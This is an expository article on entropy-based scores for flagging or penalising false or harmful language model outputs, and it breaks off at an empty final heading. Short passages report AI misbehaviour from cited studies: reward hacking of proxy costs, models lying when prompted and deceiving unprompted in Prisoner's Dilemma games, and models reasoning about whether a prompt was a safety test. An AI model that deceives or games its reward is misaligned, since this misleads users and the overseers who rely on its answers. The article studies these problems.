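# Entropy as a cost for false or harmful language model outputs: definitions, estimation and use in training

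## What an entropic cost would have to do

A large language model is a program that writes text by computing probabilities for what comes next and drawing from them. Some of its output is false or harmful, and the probabilities it already computes might help detect that output or train the model not to produce it. An "entropic cost" would be a number, computed from probabilities, that is high when an output is false or harmful and that training could reduce. Entropy is the standard measure of how uncertain an outcome is, given the probabilities.

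"Entropic cost" has no established meaning for language model outputs. The closest named quantity is probably the "hallucination cost" in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025), which measures the mismatch between the facts in a response and those in the correct answer, counting both what the response made up and what it left out. This is a sensible measure, but it doesn't involve entropy and can't be computed without the correct answer. Several existing quantities could be called an entropic cost, and the way to find out what the term might mean is to test each one against a fixed list of requirements.

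### From tokens to whole answers

Models work on tokens. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, describe these as pieces of words, often three or four characters long. (Semantic entropy, the quantity in their title, is entropy over the meanings of a model's answers instead of their wording.) Given the question and the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer s to a question x is the product of the steps:

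P(s | x) = P(s₁ | x) × P(s₂ | s₁, x) × P(s₃ | s₁, s₂, x) × …

An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9 has probability 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36. Running the same question again with a different random seed may produce a different answer. How often that happens depends partly on the temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the probabilities before each token is drawn. Farquhar and colleagues drew their samples at temperature 1. They drew one more at 0.1, where the model nearly always picks the most likely tokens, to represent its best answer.

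The 0.36 is the probability that the model writes this exact string, not the probability that the string is true. It also differs from the probability that the model makes this claim, because the same claim can be worded in other ways, each with its own probability.

Information theory has left truth out from the beginning. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) built a kind of early language model by hand. He drew words at random so that each followed the last about as often as it does in English, and got runs such as "attack on an English writer". He explicitly treated meaning as irrelevant to the engineering problem of reproducing a message at the other end of a channel. Entropy measures how hard a message is to predict, not whether it is true, so anyone who wants to use it against falsehood needs a separate way to account for truth.

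### Surprisal, entropy and KL divergence

The surprisal of an event e is the negative logarithm of its probability:

surprisal(e) = −log P(e)

Surprisals are in nats throughout, the unit for natural logarithms. One bit, the unit for base 2, is about 0.693 nats. A certain event has surprisal 0, and surprisal grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The three-token answer has surprisal −ln 0.36 = 1.02, the sum of its tokens' surprisals (0.22 + 0.69 + 0.11).

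Entropy is the average surprisal over everything that might come out:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

If a model gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, their surprisals are 0.105 and 2.303, and the entropy H is the weighted average, 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325. If both answers had probability 0.5, the entropy would be 0.693. Shannon noted that H is zero only when the outcome is certain and reaches its maximum, log n, when all n outcomes are equally likely. He also proved that, apart from the choice of unit, no other formula meets three conditions. H must vary continuously with the probabilities and rise with the number of equally likely options. When a choice is split into two successive choices, H for the whole must also equal the entropy of the first choice plus the average entropy of the second, weighted by the probabilities of the first. This last condition is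 useful for language because choosing an answer can be split into choosing a meaning and then choosing the wording.

It is important to distinguish entropy, which is a property of the whole distribution, from surprisal, which is a property of one outcome. In the two-answer example, the entropy is 0.325 whichever answer the model gives, while the surprisal is 0.105 for the first answer and 2.303 for the second.

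The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two distributions over the same outcomes:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(i) log [P(i) / Q(i)]

KL divergence is the average extra surprisal for someone who expects Q when the outcomes really come from P. If P is (0.9, 0.1) and Q is an even split, the divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2 = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.511, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, and one has to say which distribution comes first. It is never negative, it is zero only when P and Q are identical, and it is infinite if an outcome has positive probability under P but zero probability under Q. In training, developers use it to measure how far a model has moved from a fixed earlier version of itself, called the reference model.

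### Kinds of bad output

"Hallucination" covers any fluent output that is false or unsupported, whatever the cause. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different, plausible title, and none had the right title or year.

Farquhar and colleagues think the word "hallucination" lumps together errors with different causes. They single out confabulation, in which the answer is both wrong and arbitrary. In their example, a model is asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. Given identical instructions, it sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is not. The test is to ask again and see whether the answer changes.

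A confident error passes that test. For example, a model that had learned from its training text that Sydney is the capital of Australia would answer "Sydney" with high probability every time. Models can also make confident errors on questions they are able to answer correctly. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on trivia questions that each model answered correctly and consistently when asked directly. They then looked for prompts that kept a question's meaning but framed it differently and led the model to a wrong answer. The models made between 9% and 43% of these errors with high certainty.

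The two kinds of error can overlap. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. The correct answer is one, but in ten trials the model answered "2" or "3". It was wrong every time, as with a confident error, but its answer varied between trials, as with a confabulation.

A harmful output causes or contributes to damage, and it may be true. Truth and harm vary independently, and all four combinations occur. "Fado is the national music of Portugal" is true and harmless. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday on three attempts, which is false and harmless. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, the blog post that accompanies the Oxford paper, describes a lawyer who uses ChatGPT to look up precedents and gets ones that do not exist, which is false and harmful. Accurate instructions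 for making a nerve agent are true and harmful.

A cost that tracked falsehood perfectly would give accurate instructions for making a nerve agent the lowest possible score, even though more accurate instructions would do more damage. There is therefore little reason to expect one number to measure both falsehood and harm, and a cost that works well for falsehood must still be shown to work for harm.

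### Flagging, ranking and training

A number that tends to be higher for bad outputs can be used for flagging, ranking or training. Flagging is the least ambitious use. It leaves the model unchanged and picks out suspect outputs, so that the system can refuse to answer, warn the user or look something up. Farquhar and colleagues had this use in mind, and *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) proposes something similar. Ranking is more demanding because it means choosing among several outputs, for instance to show the user the best of ten answers to one question. Training turns the number into a reward or a loss that changes the model's weights, the internal settings that fix its probabilities. *TruthRL* (2025) does this with rewards for correctness instead of entropy. It found that a reward which only separates right from wrong favours accuracy,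 while a three-level reward gave the best score for truthfulness.

An entropy measure that is good enough for flagging false or harmful outputs may not be worth minimising in training. Flagging requires only that the measure correlate with such outputs in a fixed model. Training changes the model to lower the measure, and some changes that lower it also destroy the correlation.

The usual measure of a flagging score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen right answer, with ties counting as half. For example, if two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the wrong answer scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

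A detector with a respectable AUROC can still raise many false alarms. At an AUROC of about 0.8, it might catch 70% of the wrong answers while flagging 25% of the right ones. If 100 answers in 1,000 are wrong, that makes 70 correct flags and 225 mistaken ones. The right and wrong answers being compared usually come from different questions, so a score can do well by separating hard questions from easy ones, even if it cannot pick the right answer among ten answers to the same question. The AUROC of a fixed model also gives no information about what would happen if someone trained on the score.

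### Ten answers to one question

We can compare the candidates using a small imaginary example. Someone asks a model for the capital of Australia ten times, with the same prompt and a fresh random seed each time. The wording varies ("Canberra", "It's Canberra", "The capital is Canberra"), but the answers have only three meanings. Six mean Canberra, three mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. A current model would be unlikely to get this question wrong, but ten is a realistic number of samples, since Farquhar and colleagues used ten per question for answers of this length.

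The majority answer here, Canberra, is correct. With worse training text, six answers might have meant Sydney and three Canberra. The counts would still be 6, 3 and 1, so someone who sees only the counts cannot tell whether the majority answer is correct.

### Four requirements

To deserve the name, an entropic cost should meet four requirements.

1. **It attaches to a single output and not only to a question.** Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, separate uncertainty, U(x), which depends on the question x alone, from confidence, C(x, s), which depends on the question and one particular answer s. The standard form of U is the entropy over all possible answers, and the simplest form of C is the probability of s. In the Australian case U has one value for all ten answers, so it gives no grounds for preferring Canberra to Melbourne. Lin and colleagues found confidence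 the more reliable guide to whether a given response is correct. Usage is loose, though: *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that a large part of the field treats uncertainty and lack of confidence as more or less interchangeable.

2. **It is higher for bad outputs than for good ones.** This can only be a tendency, and for false answers the AUROC measures how strong it is. Uncertainty can mislead in both directions. A confident error looks safe. Meanwhile Lin and colleagues describe a question on which disagreement is innocent: as of 2023, the Philadelphia Eagles had last won the Super Bowl in either 2017 or 2018, because the game took place in February 2018 but belongs to the 2017 season.

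3. **One can compute it without already knowing the truth.** Otherwise the number is no help with new questions, which are the ones where people need a warning. The "hallucination cost" fails here. The requirement is softer for training, because developers can use questions that come with an answer key and hope that the improvement carries over to questions that do not.

4. **The easiest way to lower it is to become more truthful or less harmful.** Otherwise training on it invites reward hacking, which *RH-Detect* (2026) describes as optimising a proxy for the intended task in ways that depart from the task. Simple costs fail this requirement surprisingly easily. As Kalai and colleagues observe, a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, so a cost that counts only errors is lowest for a useless model. Ordinary exam grading, with one point for a right answer and none for a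 wrong answer or a blank, errs the other way: a blind guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so the guesser comes out ahead. Entropy has a shortcut too. A model certain to answer "Sydney" every time would have an entropy of exactly zero.

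## Physical entropy: whether a false answer costs more energy

The oldest meaning of entropy is physical, and the most literal entropic cost would be heat. If a computer gave off more heat when producing false answers than true ones, a power meter could detect false answers even if no one knew the right ones. Requiring a system to save electricity would also discourage false answers.

### The minimum heat for erasing a bit

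In physics, entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of a system fit what we can observe of it. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, connected this to computing in 1961. Erasing a bit means resetting a memory cell to a fixed state, whichever of its two states it was in before. Two possible states become one, so the cell loses k_B ln 2 of entropy. Here k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and ln 2 is the 0.693 nats that make up one bit. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much as the cell loses. At temperature T this requires heat of at least

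E = k_B T ln 2

By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at 300 K, roughly room temperature, releases at least 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. Physicists first measured the heat from erasing a single bit in 2012, and later experiments supported the prediction. Most physicists accept the principle, though a few philosophers of physics think its derivation is circular.

Real hardware uses far more energy than the minimum. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports how much energy graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most language models, use while generating text. Qwen 3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, used 0.151 joules per token in ordinary conversation on one Nvidia B200 GPU. That equals the minimum heat for erasing about 5 × 10¹⁹ bits.

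The model erases far fewer bits than that. *Position* (2026) estimates about two operations per parameter for each token, or 64 billion operations here. Even if every operation erased 32 bits, the Landauer minimum would be about 6 billionths of a joule, or one part in 26 million of the energy the chip used. If false answers erased twice as many bits as true ones, the minimum would rise by another 6 billionths of a joule, which is too little to detect with a power meter.

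### The argument that falsehood should cost energy

Several people have argued in informal, unreviewed forum posts that falsehood is physically expensive. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Processing information takes energy, and Landauer's principle sets the minimum.
2. A liar has to process more information than an honest speaker, because the liar must keep track of both the facts and the invented story.
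3. Producing a falsehood therefore takes more energy.
4. A system with limited energy, or one trained to save it, will therefore tend towards the truth.

One post adds that the energy needed to maintain a lie grows in proportion to time and eventually exceeds any fixed limit. The posts contain no measurements.

The premise about energy is sound, though the B200 uses about 800 million times that minimum per operation. The argument fails at the premise about extra processing. The ten answers about the capital of Australia show why, if we assume for simplicity that each city's name is a single token. A single run of the model gives the probabilities of both "Canberra" and "Sydney", and the software then draws one, so the chip has done the same arithmetic whether the answer is true or false.

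Studies of energy use are consistent with this. In the simplified estimates of *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026), the number of operations per token depends only on the number of parameters. In *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026), Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues model the energy of a request as a fixed amount for reading the prompt and setting up, plus an amount for each step of output. These amounts vary with the model, the hardware, the length of the prompt and the number of requests the chip handles together. The team measured them using prompts made of random tokens, which have no meaning and so can't be true or false. Chung and colleagues found that Qwen 3 32B used 0.209 joules per token when the chip handled up to 128 conversations at once and 0.151 joules, about 28% less, when it handled up to 512. The same answer can therefore use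 less energy when the chip handles more conversations at once.

However, the same arithmetic can use different amounts of energy depending on the numbers involved. In *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022), GPUs multiplied matrices of a fixed size filled with different numbers. Power rose when the numbers changed more from one row or column to the next, and a checkerboard pattern pushed the chip to its design limit. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, report that the time a matrix multiplication takes also depends on the numbers in it. Different text means different numbers, so two answers of equal length may well use slightly different amounts of energy. But there is no obvious reason why neighbouring numbers should differ more when the answer is false.

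### Gamal Eldin's test of token entropy

In *Descriptive versus Regulatory Uncertainty in Bounded Predictive Systems*, Gamal Eldin (2026) accepts that the hardware uses the same energy for true and false answers and calls this "thermodynamic decoupling". Gamal Eldin then draws the much stronger conclusion that token entropy (the entropy of the model's distribution over the next token) gives no information about whether an output is right. If this were correct, token entropy would be useless as a cost.

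The theoretical part of the case is a theorem with a short proof. The model's weights, the temperature setting and the text so far completely determine the token entropy. The calculation does not involve error, so Gamal Eldin concludes that entropy is independent of whether the task is familiar or requires the model to generalise beyond its training.

This doesn't follow, because a quantity that depends only on the text can still vary with the error rate when some texts are harder than others. Suppose a model gives the right answer probability 0.99 on one question and 0.5 on another, with a single wrong answer taking up the rest. The entropies are 0.056 and 0.693 nats, and the error rates are 1% and 50%. The text fixes the entropy in both cases, yet the entropy is higher where the model makes more mistakes. The chip does the same amount of arithmetic for both questions. Energy can therefore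 be independent of the error rate when entropy is not, although the paper treats the two conditions as equivalent.

The experimental part used 18 physics tasks in three groups of six. The first group had textbook questions, such as the orbital period of a planet four times as far from the Sun as the Earth. The second had questions with altered laws of physics, such as gravity that falls off with distance to the power 2.5. The third had extreme scenarios, such as electromagnetism in a spacetime with two time dimensions. Gamal Eldin ran three Llama models on all 18 tasks, averaged the token entropy over each response and had the answers marked by hand.

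| Model | Textbook tasks | Changed laws | Extreme cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.339 nats, 4 of 6 right | 0.361 nats, 1 of 6 right | 0.357 nats, 1 of 6 right |
| Llama 8B | 0.360 nats, 4 of 6 right | 0.354 nats, 0 of 6 right | 0.332 nats, 1 of 6 right |
| Llama 70B | 0.091 nats, 6 of 6 right | 0.103 nats, 4 of 6 right | 0.102 nats, 1 of 6 right |

Within each model, the groups' average entropy differed by only 0.011 to 0.028 nats, while accuracy ranged from 0% to 100% across the whole table. None of the entropy differences was statistically significant. Reruns at higher temperatures gave similar results.

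With six tasks per group, this is weak evidence that entropy is flat. Entropy varied so much between tasks in the two smaller models that the experiment could reliably have detected only differences of about 0.15 nats or more. Gamal Eldin acknowledges the problem and suggests using at least 30 tasks. The threshold for calling entropy "flat", set in advance at 0.10 nats, is also very loose for the largest model. Its entropy averaged 0.091 nats on textbook tasks, so it could have doubled on the harder tasks and still counted as flat. This model's statistics also seem to contain an error. If the published standard deviations describe the spread over six tasks, comparing the textbook and extreme groups gives a p-value of about 0.1, but the paper reports no p-value below 0.568.

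A more basic problem is that the experiment compares groups of tasks instead of comparing right answers with wrong ones. One group could have four right answers at 0.30 nats and two wrong ones at 0.42, while another has one right answer at 0.24 and five wrong ones at 0.36. Both groups would average 0.34 nats, yet every wrong answer would have higher entropy than every right one, giving entropy a perfect AUROC of 1. The published averages can't rule this out, and studies that compare right answers with wrong ones find that token entropy predicts errors to some extent.

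The experiment doesn't test the physical claim either, because it didn't measure power. Gamal Eldin proposes to fix the decoupling with brain-inspired hardware in which larger prediction errors cause larger weight updates, which use more energy. But the paper defines error as the gap between the output and the correct answer, so this hardware, like the "hallucination cost", would need the correct answer before it could tie energy use to error.

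### Whether lying takes extra computation

A weaker version of the energy argument is more plausible, namely that lying might take more tokens even if each false token takes no more energy than a true one. Many current models write out working notes, called reasoning tokens, before they answer. Generating more of these tokens takes more time and electricity, so their number is a rough measure of effort. People generally take longer to respond when they lie, and psychologists attribute this partly to the work of holding back the truth.

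A false answer could take extra effort only if it is a lie, meaning that the model has the right answer available but gives another. A penalty based on that effort would miss both confident errors from learned falsehoods and confabulations, because in those cases the model has no right answer to withhold.

The most direct evidence comes from Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*. They repeatedly put 210 multiple-choice questions to three open models, telling each model to play a truth-teller, a liar or a "bullshitter" who doesn't care what is true. Telling the truth took 10% fewer reasoning tokens than lying in Gemma, 51% fewer in GPT-OSS and 68% fewer in Qwen. Gemma also skipped reasoning in 28% of its runs as a truth-teller, compared with 6% as a liar. Morales and colleagues didn't measure energy,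 but response time rose closely with the number of tokens, and the lies almost certainly used more electricity than truthful answers.

It is less clear that lying itself was the reason. Morales and colleagues expected the bullshitter to reason least, since it has no need to work out the truth, but it used about as many tokens as the liar in Gemma and GPT-OSS, and 29% more than the liar in Qwen. As a bullshitter, GPT-OSS gave the correct answer 76% of the time, yet it used about twice as many tokens as when it played a truth-teller. Much of the extra reasoning may come from being given an odd role, an explanation the researchers say they can't rule out. In some of the notes, the models tried to work out what the role required or considered whether the prompt was a safety test.

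The experiment also doesn't show whether keeping a lie consistent across several answers takes effort, because each answer was a single letter and the models started afresh with every question. One of the unreviewed forum posts proposes testing this by having a model insist that Paris is the capital of Germany through a series of hostile follow-up questions. Researchers would compare its tokens, response time and contradictions with those of an honest run. The honest run would need equally hostile questions, because a long conversation uses more energy per token whether or not the model is lying. At the same limit of 128 simultaneous requests, Chung and colleagues measured 0.312 joules per token for long problem-solving responses and 0.209 for shorter conversational ones.

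There is little evidence about lies that nobody asked for. In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) had 18 models play games similar to the Prisoner's Dilemma, where they could message the other player beforehand. All of them misrepresented their actions in at least some conditions. According to Morales and colleagues, four models in a later version of the study wrote longer reasoning when they misrepresented themselves. Morales and colleagues also cite a hackathon report in which GPT-3.5-turbo wrote fewer tokens when deceiving, but that model doesn't write reasoning tokens, so the count covered only its visible output.

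Even if lies do tend to take longer, token count would be a poor way to flag them. Chung and colleagues found that Qwen 3 32B averaged 627 tokens in conversation and 7,035 when solving problems. This elevenfold difference is much larger than the effect of lying in any of the three models, so a simple threshold would mostly flag hard questions.

Training a model to use fewer tokens could make it less honest. Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Lie*, gave models dilemmas in which being honest means giving something up, such as whether to correct a manager who has praised you for a colleague's work when this means losing a raise. When the models had to choose immediately, they favoured honesty about 80% of the time. They were more likely to choose it when they reasoned first, and longer reasoning generally increased the effect. A model trained to use fewer tokens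 could do so by reasoning less, which would lead it to recommend deception more often on these dilemmas.

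## Probability and entropy of the tokens in an answer

A model's token probabilities are a more direct guide to its errors than electricity use or answer length. Obtaining them takes almost no extra computation, because the model already calculates them to generate the answer. The simplest candidates for an entropic cost need only one answer and its token probabilities.

### Scores for one short answer

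Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia and it answers "It's Canberra." For simplicity, this example treats each word and the full stop as separate tokens and uses made-up probabilities.

| Step | Options | Token written | Surprisal (nats) | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It's 0.5, The 0.3, That 0.2 | It's | 0.693 | 1.030 |
| 2 | Canberra 0.6, Sydney 0.3, Melbourne 0.1 | Canberra | 0.511 | 0.898 |
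| 3 | full stop 0.9, comma 0.1 | full stop | 0.105 | 0.325 |

For an answer of m tokens, with sₜ the token written at step t and Hₜ the token entropy at that step, the main scores are:

- Total surprisal: −Σ log P(sₜ | x, s₁ … sₜ₋₁) = 0.693 + 0.511 + 0.105 = 1.309.
- Surprisal per token: the total divided by m, here 0.436. Many papers report perplexity instead, which is e raised to this number, here 1.55.
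- Mean token entropy: (1/m) Σ Hₜ = 0.751.
- Maximum token entropy: the largest Hₜ, here 1.030.

If the model had written "Sydney" at step 2, the total surprisal would have risen to 2.002, but the entropy at that step would still have been 0.898. The mean and maximum entropy would change only if the choice of city affected the entropy of later steps, so token entropy is a poor way to choose between two answers that differ in a single word.

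### Facts, wording and what to say next

The uncertainty at step 1 is about wording, at step 2 about a fact, and at step 3 about whether the answer continues. Only about 40% of the entropy in this answer concerns the fact, and entropy is highest at the first word, where every option is harmless.

Uncertainty about wording can give a true answer a higher surprisal than a false one. Suppose a model is asked whose name gave us the word "algorithm", and it gives 95% of its probability to the correct answer, the ninth-century mathematician al-Khwarizmi. His name has several spellings, and the one the model writes takes four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.99, which multiply to 0.40. On another question, the model wrongly answers "Sydney", a single token with probability 0.75. The true answer has a total surprisal of 0.914, and the false one has 0.288. Adding up the probabilities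 of all the spellings first, as semantic entropy does for answers with the same meaning, would give the true claim a surprisal of 0.051.

Dividing by length fixes this case, with the true answer scoring 0.228 per token and the false one 0.288, but only because the later pieces of a long name are nearly certain once the model has begun it. Padding a false answer with predictable tokens can lower its average in the same way. If the model had answered "The capital of Australia is Sydney." with token probabilities 0.3, 0.95, 0.9, 0.99, 0.99, 0.3 and 0.9, the total surprisal would be 2.690, about twice that of "It's Canberra.", but the surprisal per token would be 0.384 against 0.436, so averaging would favour the false answer.

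*UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) also describes how total probability is biased by length, and how dividing by length can overcorrect and penalise short answers. *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence* (2025) points out that even after this division, one unusual word can lower the score of a whole answer.

The length bias sometimes helps to detect wrong answers. *TokUR* (2025) reports that on three sets of maths problems, dividing total log-probability by length made it worse at detecting wrong solutions, and that length alone was a competitive detector. Total log-probability may therefore do well on such problems partly because it falls as solutions get longer, and longer solutions are more often wrong.

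### The entropy production rate

Moslonka, Garnier and colleagues (2025), in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, adapted mean token entropy to services that reveal only the K most likely tokens at each step. Their entropy production rate (EPR) is

EPR = −(1/m) Σₜ Σₖ pₜₖ log₂ pₜₖ

where pₜₖ is the probability of the k-th most likely token at step t, and k runs from 1 to K. The "rate" is an average per token, in bits, and despite the name it has nothing to do with heat. For "It's Canberra." it is 1.08 bits if the service lists all the options.

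WEPR, a weighted version, learns a separate weight for each rank, so the second most likely token can count for more than the tenth. It also adds the largest contribution each rank makes anywhere in the answer, so one uncertain token can raise the score of an otherwise confident answer. Learning the weights requires answers already marked right or wrong.

Moslonka and colleagues tested four models of 8 to 24 billion parameters, with K = 15, on two sets of trivia-style questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions. They trained WEPR only on TriviaQA. Another language model marked the answers and agreed with human markers on 95.7% of a sample of 1,333. A third test used 50 questions about an 81-page financial report, which the models answered both with and without the relevant pages. The detector's task was to identify the answers produced without those pages. The comparison method, SelfCheckGPT, measures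 how well an answer agrees with ten others to the same question.

| Test | SelfCheckGPT | EPR | WEPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.701–0.811 | 0.746–0.814 | 0.820–0.858 |
| WebQuestions | 0.593–0.662 | 0.625–0.682 | 0.648–0.732 |
| Missing pages | 0.642–0.797 | 0.731–0.910 | 0.818–0.936 |

These are the lowest and highest AUROCs among the four models. Plain EPR beat SelfCheckGPT on three of the four models in each trivia test, although it needs only one answer and SelfCheckGPT needs eleven. The drop on WebQuestions suggests that the scores may not generalize well to new questions. The high scores on the financial report are weaker evidence of detecting false answers, because the labels record only whether the model had the pages.

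EPR can be high because the model is uncertain about style rather than about a fact, especially at the start of an answer. It also fails to detect errors the model makes with high confidence.

### The Calibrated Entropy Score

In May 2026 a team at JPMorganChase proposed a score that combines the mean and maximum token entropy. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* calls it the Calibrated Entropy Score, or CES:

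CES = √[F(mean entropy) × F(maximum entropy)]

F(h) is the share of token entropies at or below h in a reference set of answers. If the mean token entropy of "It's Canberra." exceeded 80% of the reference values and the maximum exceeded 90%, CES would be √(0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.85. The reference set should ideally contain only correct answers, but a version that uses all answers without checking whether they are correct did equally well.

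The experiments covered ten models, from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4.1, and eight question-answering benchmarks, usually with 500 questions each. Across the 80 model-benchmark pairs, the median AUROC was 0.653 for CES, 0.652 for both perplexity and mean token entropy, and 0.562 for answer length.

A gain of 0.001 hardly justifies a new score. CES did win outright in 43 of the 80 combinations when the team compared seven single-answer methods. But such a small gain could arise because the team tried 44 ways of summarising the entropies, of which it reports the chosen formula ranked best, or because it built the reference set from the same answers it used for testing.

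The better-known claim is that CES is statistically indistinguishable from methods that sample many answers. Its average rank among 17 methods was 6.29, against 6.16 for the best, and the test could separate only methods whose ranks differed by at least 2.78. This shows that no method was consistently best, but methods can still differ widely in a particular case. On TriviaQA with Llama 3 8B, for example, a method that compares numerical summaries of ten answers scored 0.863 and CES scored 0.719. Matching the other methods is also a modest achievement here, since at an AUROC of 0.65, a detector that flags 25% of the right answers might catch only about 45% of the wrong ones.

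The paper also proves that the error rates of CES fall exponentially as answers get longer, provided that token entropies are independent and false answers have higher entropy on average. However, the bound is weak for answers of ordinary length. The upper bound on the false alarm rate is exp[−2m(μ − μ₀)² / (log d)²], where m is the number of tokens in the answer, μ₀ is the average entropy in correct answers, μ is the level used to set the alarm and d is the number of candidate tokens used to calculate entropy. If μ is 0.1 nats above μ₀ and d is 128,000, an answer needs about 21,000 tokens to guarantee a false alarm rate below 5%. Using only the top 20 candidate tokens reduces this to about 1,300, but the answers in the experiments had at most 256.

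The order of the entropies may hold additional information. In *ShED-HD*, Vathul, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network on the first 64 token entropies of each answer from Llama 3.2 1B. The network did better than classifiers trained on the model's activations on questions from a new dataset, and about as well on questions from a familiar one. Like WEPR, it needs marked answers.

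### Reading the same outputs as energies

Before a model has probabilities it has logits, which are raw scores for each token. It turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing by the sum:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

This division discards the overall level of the logits, so logits of 12 and 11 give the same probabilities, 0.73 and 0.27, as logits of 2 and 1. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) showed that this level can be used to define an "energy", a score that is low for inputs likely under the model. The term comes from statistical physics and does not refer to electricity use.

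Minut, Dewidar and Masi (2026), in *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models*, applied this idea to text. One can compute the energy of the text so far as minus the latest token's logit at the step where the model wrote it, or as −log Σ exp(zₖ) at the next step. In a consistent energy model, the two values would be equal. They call the difference "spilled energy" and use it to detect errors.

Ordinary training does not push the two readings to match. Adding 10 to every logit at one step changes the spilled energy by 10 but leaves all the probabilities, and therefore the training loss, unchanged. A large spill is therefore not an error in itself, and only experiments can show whether the score is useful.

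Spilled energy had average AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.77 across nine benchmarks on two versions each of Llama 3 and Mistral, compared with 0.50 to 0.63 for the raw logit of the answer and 0.62 to 0.66 for classifiers trained on activations. The classifiers' averages come mostly from tests on datasets they were not trained on. The comparison leaves out perplexity and mean token entropy, so it doesn't show whether spilled energy beats these simpler scores. Results varied widely between tasks. For the instruction-tuned Llama, spilled energy scored 0.93 on one version of the HotpotQA question set and 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, on film reviews.

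The score's performance depends heavily on which tokens it covers. Minut and colleagues prompted the model for a brief answer to locate the exact answer tokens, such as "Rome", and ignored the rest. This raised the average AUROC of spilled energy by about 24 points to 0.73, so without it the score was apparently no better than guessing. False alarms came mainly from punctuation and from words at the start of sentences, where many continuations are acceptable. The same uncertainty about wording and what to say next affects token entropy.

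### Getting the probabilities

Energies must be computed from logits, not log-probabilities, because converting logits to log-probabilities removes their overall level. Anyone running an open model can read the logits, but a commercial service's programming interface (API) usually returns less than that.

When Moslonka and colleagues wrote their paper in 2025, OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for at most 20 tokens per step. The JPMorganChase team also collected the top 20 for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o mini, and notes that some providers return no log-probabilities. Users of those providers see only the text, so they cannot get any of the scores above directly from the service. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) addresses this case and describes it as increasingly common.

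EPR and *Entropy Sentinel* (2026) leave the probabilities in a truncated list as they are, while *HALT* (2026) rescales them to add up to 1. If a service listed only Canberra (0.6) and Sydney (0.3), the entropy would be 0.668 nats without rescaling and 0.637 with it, when the true value is 0.898.

*AdaKP* (2026) says that rescaling can also overestimate the entropy if a single high-probability token lies outside the list. This cannot happen when the list contains the most likely tokens, because rescaling then moves probability from less likely tokens to more likely ones, which can only lower the entropy. The paper's upper limit on the error is still correct. With 5% of the probability missing and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the limit is about 0.8 nats, which is more than the average token entropy of any of the three models in Gamal Eldin's tests.

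The error is usually much smaller. *HALT* found that the top 20 tokens held between 95% and 99.7% of the probability across 12 models. In one model that Moslonka and colleagues examined, the tokens outside the top ten held less than 0.01% of the probability at the median step. But most steps are easy, and the list omits the most probability when the model spreads it widely, which is where entropy matters. Even so, longer lists may not help much with detection, since the AUROC in Moslonka and colleagues' tests levelled off at around eight to ten tokens.

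Lowering the temperature to 0.5 would change the probabilities of the three cities from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and reduce the entropy from 0.898 to 0.594. But Moslonka and colleagues report that OpenAI's API and vLLM, a popular program for running open models, typically return log-probabilities as if the temperature were 1, whatever the user has chosen. This keeps the scores comparable across settings, but at a temperature of 0.5 the model would answer "Canberra" with probability 0.78, not the reported 0.6. Temperature still affects which answer the model writes, though lowering it from 1 to 0.6 changed the AUROC by less than one point in the one model that Moslonka and colleagues checked.

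### What post-training does to the probabilities

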